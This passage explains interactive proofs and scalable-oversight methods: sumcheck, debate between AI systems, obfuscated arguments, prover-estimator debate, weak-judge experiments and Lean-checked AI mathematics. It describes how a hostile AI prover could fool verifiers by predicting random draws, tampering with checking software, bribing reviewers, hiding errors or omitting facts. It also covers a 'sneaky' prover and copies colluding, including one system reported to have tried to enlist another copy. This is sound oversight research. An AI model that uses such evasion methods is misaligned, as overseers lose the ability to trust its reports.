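Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. If he sends the true expression, 3X + 1, the verifier will see that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. He has to send a false one, such as 4X + 1, whose values are 1 and 5, so it passes the first check. But 4X + 1 and 3X + 1 are equal only when X is 0. If she draws 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance, he can answer honestly from then on and she will accept the false sum.

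If she draws 7 instead, he has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 29, though the true sum is 22. He needs a second false expression, such as 15Y + 7, which gives 7 when Y is 0 and 22 when Y is 1. It agrees with the true expression, 8Y + 7, only when Y is 0. If she then draws 10, his expression gives 157, which is 56 modulo 101. She calculates that g(7, 10) is 87, so she rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another, until he makes a claim simple enough for the verifier to check. He escapes only if she happens to draw a number at which a false expression equals the true one. She can see from g that each honest expression must be a straight line, and she rejects anything else. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo 101, because 101 is prime. A cheating prover therefore has at most about a 2 per cent chance of surviving both rounds.

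The verifier saves no work in this example, because she could have added four numbers herself. But if g had 40 variables, the sum would have over a trillion terms, and the protocol would take only 40 rounds. The verifier has to evaluate the original formula only once, at the end (Feist 2023, *SUMCHECK Quickie*). If each honest expression is again a straight line and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 10<sup>18</sup>, a cheating prover's chance of success is at most about 40 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

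### From sums to games

A sum can also represent a question of logic. When x and y are each 0 or 1, x + y − xy equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding its values over all four cases gives 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true. A prover can use the same trick to prove how many solutions a much longer logical puzzle has, including that it has none. Proving that there are none had seemed out of reach. You can prove that three colours are enough for a map by showing a colouring, but no colouring can show that a map needs four.

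Lund and colleagues first proved their result for a different count, the number of ways to pair up a group of boys with a group of girls so that each boy knows the girl he is paired with. For 20 boys and 20 girls, the chance that their protocol accepts a false count is less than one in 100 trillion. *Lecture Notes 22*, a handout for a university course, dates their result to 13 December 1989 and the next advance, by Adi Shamir, to 26 December.

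Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the claims with interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those that a computer could settle, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim (the class PSPACE). One half of the theorem limits provers. A computer with that much memory and no deadline could go through every conversation the verifier might have, reusing the same memory each time, and calculate the best chance that any prover has of convincing her. Even an all-powerful prover therefore can't prove anything to her that such a computer couldn't settle on its own.

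The other half covers many games. Suppose a board game must end within 40 moves, and the prover claims that White can force a win. This means White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. A final position has value 1 if White has won and 0 otherwise. When Black chooses between two moves that lead to positions with values a and b, White needs to win after both, so we multiply the values to get ab. When White chooses, one win is enough, so the value is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The whole game becomes one enormous arithmetical expression, whose value is 1 if White can force a win. The prover and verifier work through it one move at a time, with the verifier's random numbers replacing the players' choices.

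Here, unlike in the sum, each multiplication can double the highest power in the expression, so after 40 moves the prover might have to send an expression with a trillion terms. Shamir found a way to keep the powers low, and Shen later found a simpler one. Shen's method replaces x² with x, which doesn't change the value when x stands for a real choice between two moves, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The verifier can check each replacement with another random question.

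The limit on the number of moves is essential because each move adds at least one round of questions. The surprising result in Barrington and Maciel (2000, *Lecture 14*) is that a verifier who asks random questions can take the place of a clever opponent. In a real game, the best test of White's claim is to play against the best possible Black player, but the verifier does not need to play well.

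Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* illustrates this with a story he learned from Steven Rudich. A man claims to be God and, as evidence, beats Kasparov at chess. He then says nobody can ever beat him when he plays White. An onlooker objects that the crowd would die before trying every sequence of moves. But a short series of random questions, each following from the last, would convince the crowd or expose the man.

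A proof that White can force a win covers every possible opponent, including any that nobody has thought of. A record of wins could not establish this, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

### Why motives don't matter

Bob could sensibly let Alice bet for him only if she was unlikely to be hostile, but the verifier's guarantee holds even if the prover is certain to be hostile. She doesn't need to know what he wants or how he thinks, because the proof of soundness covers every possible prover. The crane program reasoned about its successor in the same way, using only statements about every plan the successor might choose.

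The prover's persuasiveness doesn't help him either, because the verifier in the sumcheck protocol, unlike Persi's listener, only has to check whether two numbers are equal. He also gains nothing by studying a copy of her program beforehand, the way KataGo's attacker studied KataGo, because the program doesn't contain the numbers she will draw.

The protocol is secure only if the prover cannot predict those numbers. Suppose the prover in the small example knew that her first draw would be 7. He could claim that the sum was 6 and send 34X + 87. Modulo 101, this is 87 at 0 and 20 at 1, which add up to 6, and it is 22 at 7, which is the true value. He could answer honestly from then on, and she would be certain to accept the false claim. So a verifier is not safe if she gets her random numbers from a computer that the prover may have tampered with.

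The theorem also covers only the prover's replies to the verifier's questions. A real AI system might alter the verifier's software or bribe the person who reads out the result. People would have to try to prevent this by other means, and a small, simple checking program is easier to secure than a whole institution.

Some methods offer a weaker guarantee than a proof, called an argument. An argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, so cheating is infeasible but not impossible. Goldreich and colleagues mention work of this kind that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Relying on that difficulty may be sensible against human criminals, but against a much more capable mind it requires predicting what that mind cannot do, which an interactive proof does not.

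### Checking work done elsewhere

In the early theory, even an honest prover had to do a vast amount of work, since the aim was to find out what anyone could prove. In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum considered a more practical situation, where a weak device sends a calculation to a stronger computer that it doesn't trust and needs proof that the answer is right. One of their examples is SETI@home, where volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of alien life. A malicious volunteer could have falsely reported that a recording contained nothing.

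The honest prover in their protocol needs only a reasonable amount of time, and the verifier needs much less than it would take to do the calculation herself. As in the original definition, a dishonest prover has unlimited power. How much time the verifier saves depends on the depth of the calculation, the number of steps it would take if unlimited processors could share the work. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions one after another, but only 20 steps if many processors add them in pairs. The verifier can check a shallow calculation like this quickly. If each step needs the result of the one before, the method may save her no time.

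Their protocol goes through the calculation backwards, layer by layer, and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before. It ends with a claim about the original data, which the verifier has. ZKProof (2020), a post on a site about proofs of this kind, calls sumcheck the one "hammer" needed to design an efficient interactive proof, though other techniques can give shorter proofs.

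If the artificial general's staff had approved its program but had to run it on somebody else's computers, they could use delegated computation. They could check a proof that the approved program produced a particular order from the day's reports, instead of repeating the calculation on a second machine. This would protect them against tampering, but it would not show whether the order was wise. If the program had a flaw like KataGo's, the proof would confirm only that the flawed program had run correctly.

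Lund and colleagues' result also lets someone check an untrusted program by using the program itself as the prover. Suppose a program is meant to count the ways of pairing up boys and girls. The checker asks it for one count, then asks the protocol's follow-up questions, which all ask for counts of the same kind. She will find, with high confidence, either that the first answer is right or that the program makes mistakes.

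For this problem, she can even get a reliable answer for any particular table from a program that is only usually right. Each instance is a square table of numbers. She adds different nonzero multiples of a random table to the original and asks the program about each result. Each result is, by itself, a completely random table, so the program will probably answer correctly. The correct answers all lie on one curve, and with enough of them she can work out the answer for the original table. A table with nine rows requires ten questions. If the program is wrong on 1 per cent of tables, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that all ten answers are right, even if the program always fails on the original table.

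Good average performance therefore guarantees good worst-case performance here, although it did not for KataGo. The counts follow an exact algebraic rule that connects every table to the others. No known rule would let a player work out how to handle a ring of stones from KataGo's output on ten ordinary positions.

### Two provers in separate rooms

The verifier can check even more if she has two provers who cannot communicate with each other once the questions begin. Suppose they claim that three colours are enough for a map with far more regions than anyone could list. She can ask one prover for the colours of two neighbouring regions and the other for the colour of one of them. The second prover doesn't know which neighbour she asked the first about, so he can't adjust his answer to fit. To be sure of passing, the provers must answer from a single colouring they agreed on beforehand.

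This simple version would rarely catch a colouring with only one mistake. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved the problem with polynomials, much as in sumcheck, and showed that two provers can convince a verifier of any claim that has a written proof of exponential length. Reading such a proof would take her far too long, but she can question two provers who have supposedly agreed on its contents.

The provers may plan together in advance, so they could be two copies of the same AI system. Agreement between copies is normally worthless as evidence, but a verifier can learn from them by asking each one different questions and checking whether the answers fit together. The guarantee fails if the copies can exchange messages during the questioning, so anyone using this method with a system like GPT-5.6 Sol, which has tried to enlist another copy of itself, would have to prevent this.

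### What a proof leaves open

Aaronson, in *Logicians on safari*, says that an alien with enormous computing power could prove to people who has the winning strategy in chess, without their having to trust it. This is possible because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win. To prove that the general's plan will end the war by winter with few civilian deaths, someone would first have to write down the possible enemy actions, the effects of weapons and the meaning of "few", and the proof would hold only for the war they had described. The crane program's proofs have the same limit.

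The prover also needs enough computing power to produce the proof, and intelligence may not make up for a lack of it. To prove how many solutions a logical puzzle with 100 variables has, the prover may need to add up about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. Leela can judge a chess position very well without being able to prove that White can force a win, because its judgement comes from a trained network and a limited search. A superintelligence would presumably be unable to prove most of its useful beliefs either. If the staff accepted only what it could prove, they would lose much of the benefit of asking it.

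A failed proof is not evidence that a claim is false, because completeness applies only to a prover who follows the rules, and this one may be incompetent or unwilling. A hostile prover's one useful freedom is choosing what to prove. He could give the ministers rigorous proofs of ten true statements in favour of a plan and omit an eleventh that would have changed their minds. Debates between AI systems partly address this problem by giving an opponent a reason to raise the missing point.

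A verifier who has seen a proof of one claim still knows little about what the prover will do next. A commenter on Aaronson's fable pointed out that there might be a special trick for winning from the opening position in chess. The man could know it and still be a poor judge of other positions. The commenter suggested testing him on many positions drawn at random from a suitable distribution, and asking for a proof each time. That could establish his mastery of the game, but he might still decide to lose. The crowd could guard against this by asking him to prove, after each of his moves, that White can still force a win. They could then rely on every move he had made, though they would have no such assurance about his next one.

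## Weaker judges of stronger AI systems: debate and machine-checked proofs

An interactive proof protects the verifier from a hostile prover, but only if someone can state the claim as exact mathematics. In the proof about who wins a board game, the verifier replaces the players' choices with random numbers, which she can do because she has a formula for the result. People have no such formula for their own judgement. A minister can say whether a war plan is acceptable if the enemy attacks or if it doesn't, but can't judge the plan when the answer to "does the enemy attack?" is a number such as 57 instead of yes or no.

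Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's, fail when the verifier relies on a source of answers it can query but not inspect, such as human judgement. The verifier can still check a powerful prover if a second prover argues against the first.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The agents may give the same answer, so the rules never force either of them to lie.

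Suppose a judge asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one branch of a huge tree of possible points and replies. The agents choose that branch, as each looks for the other's weakest point.

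A novice who can't tell whether a Go move by AlphaZero is good can use the same method. The novice asks a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, asks the first copy to respond, and so on until the game ends. Anyone who knows the rules can then count the score.

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

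### What the judge could settle in theory

Their mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a computer program that has a modest amount of time. Alone, the program can settle only questions that are easy to answer. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. With two opposing advisers who play perfectly, and enough rounds, it can settle any question in PSPACE. Shamir had shown that interactive proofs can settle the same class of problems, with random questions from the program in place of an opposing adviser.

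For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't count them but can add, and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. If she correctly says that there are 15 up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, which is one too many, and Bob picks that half. She then has to split that half too. After about seven splits she is left with a false claim about one number, perhaps that 100 is prime, which the judge can check. For a range up to 10<sup>30</sup>, about 100 splits would be enough.

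Bob can do this only if he knows the true count for each range. The theorem assumes both advisers have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues say their complexity-theory arguments are only analogies. The same is true of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which proves that the judge needs to consult very little of the debate. The number of places the judge must look at grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles that number.

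### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where the error was. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because factoring is well known to be hard. They could not find a comparable warning sign in the physics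 arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and a debate repeatedly halves it until one step is left for the judge. An honest debater who has to guess each time which half contains the mistake has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. A mistake in an ordinary argument can be confined to one step, whereas in the sumcheck protocol a lie shows up at almost every number the verifier might draw.

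The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because some true claims have no short argument. But when the honest debater makes a long argument, the opponent can claim that it has a mistake somewhere and admit to not knowing where. The judge then hears almost the same exchange whichever side is honest.

Barnes and Christiano also think experts can be justifiably confident in many more claims than they can support with an argument a layperson could check step by step, much as the chess engine Leela can judge a position without being able to prove who will win.

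### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in advance, in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The researchers call this doubly-efficient debate because the judge and the honest debater both need only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. If the argument is a legal contract, the judge might read only a few sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

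One version of debate uses probabilities because human judgements vary. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

This version requires the answer not to be too sensitive to the raters. If every probability in the argument moved by one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given answer must move by less than K points. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The number is presumably that high because it made the proof easier to write, and a practical version should need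 far fewer. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem with the proof-checking program Lean, mainly to learn how to use Lean.

The more serious restriction is that Alice must be able to write out the argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version that people can judge may be far too long to write even when a version that an AI system can judge is short. The theorem also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step, and that those judgments are correct.

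### Putting odds on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Alice break up her argument as she goes along, and Bob puts a probability on each of her subclaims instead of having to find her mistake. Alice scores points by choosing a subclaim and correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

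Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 75 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, it will be true three times in four, so she gains nothing on average by calling his figure too high or too low. Hiding the mistake from Bob therefore doesn't help Alice if she can't find it either.

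Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the question is. That factor grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round. One term in it is 128 for two subclaims, 16,384 for four and about 11 billion for ten.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. If each of those studies has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being false. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true is much less stable. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, each step might have a 99 per cent chance of being true, but the conclusion is certainly false.

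So the protocol will reject a true conclusion if Alice can find only fragile arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Ministers who used it might turn down a sound plan, but a dishonest general would not gain by making the case too complicated to check.

An earlier version of this paper had a mistake in the definition of stability in its main theorem. Three of the six researchers found and corrected it.

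### How weaker judges did

Irving and colleagues ran the first small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to name a digit from four or six of its pixels. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins if the lie can change | Honest side wins if the liar names a digit first |
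|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairer comparison with the second, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both. In the last column it chose between only two. Making the liar commit to one answer clearly helped, but some of the gain comes from the easier question. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, and they knew more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better.

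In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read, using quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges. Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge was a weaker model but saw everything the debaters saw. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when no information was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently improve on letting them answer alone.

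In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a single adviser's work easier to check. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. One prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that it accepted. As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the first prover's solutions, but the sneaky prover became better at fooling them.

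Later experiments show more clearly when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The judge did better than with a lone consultant only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

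With two pairs of models, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and once a critic joined, the judges checked claims much less often. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is some evidence against relying on a long exchange to bring out the truth, at least for problems where the judge can check claims.

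*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped some judges but not others. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. If debate had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 4 and 7 per cent of the time respectively, so the fall in particular may not be real.

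The weakest judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. The weakest judges scored 6.3 per cent higher on average than with a debate, but two stronger groups of judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 per cent lower. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation would also be risky if the advisers had reason to agree on the same lie, because a judge who relies on their consensus has no opponent to expose it.

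### Persuasion without an opponent

A judge who doesn't check claims has to go by how convincing they sound. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

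The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts did as well as an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Irving and colleagues' game already limits the length of statements, and this result is a reason to keep the limit strict.

Persuasiveness alone does not show whether claims are accurate. In 2025, Hackenburg and other researchers found that the models and instructions that persuaded people most also produced less accurate claims. But a newer chatbot tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7 per cent of its claims passed a threshold for accuracy.

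Hackenburg and colleagues tested a persuader talking to one person, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. In a debate, an equally fast and fluent opponent could supply whatever the persuader left out. That should cancel much of the persuader's advantage, but only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, and the results on obfuscated arguments give reason to doubt that this is always so.

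### A judge that only checks steps

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so fluency makes no difference. Because the prover writes out every step, checking requires no opponent or random questions. This makes mathematics the most favourable case for a weak judge.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. Most results took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts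 include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean.

For a result with a Lean proof, mathematicians can accept that the formal statement is true without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. They still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean checks the proof, not whether the statement expresses what was intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, a famous open problem. They write that, for every number N, there are two different primes p and q above N such that p − q is at most 2. This is easy to prove, because p − q is negative whenever q is larger than p. Lean would correctly accept the proof,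 but the original problem would still be open.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. On 8 September, before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studies the paper to learn why the result holds may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

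Lean does not check whether a result is new or properly credits earlier work. Experts who examined ten results that OpenAI announced in August told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean also doesn't make a proof understandable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) describes a mathematician who could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

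### Manuscripts without a formal proof

The other 58 per cent of the main results have a written argument but no mechanical check. Mathematicians can treat these arguments as promising leads, but they need a specialist to read the proof before they rely on the theorem. OpenAI says that some of these results could have problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. Techno-Science attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. These 17 are about 2.4 per cent of the total, a minimum because nobody could have read all 722 carefully in that time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.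 He is mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof.

By November 2026, there seemed to be no public report of outside mathematicians confirming any individual manuscript. Only a few weeks had passed, and major results usually take months or years to review. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

Outsiders can check even less when OpenAI withholds the proof. In late October, the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it.

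Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A list of failures would help people judge how selective the release was, but not how many of the published proofs are wrong. They could estimate that by having specialists check a random sample of the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs. If all 60 manuscripts in a sample were correct, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the rest were wrong. The sample would have to be random, because specialists choosing for themselves would probably start with the famous problems.
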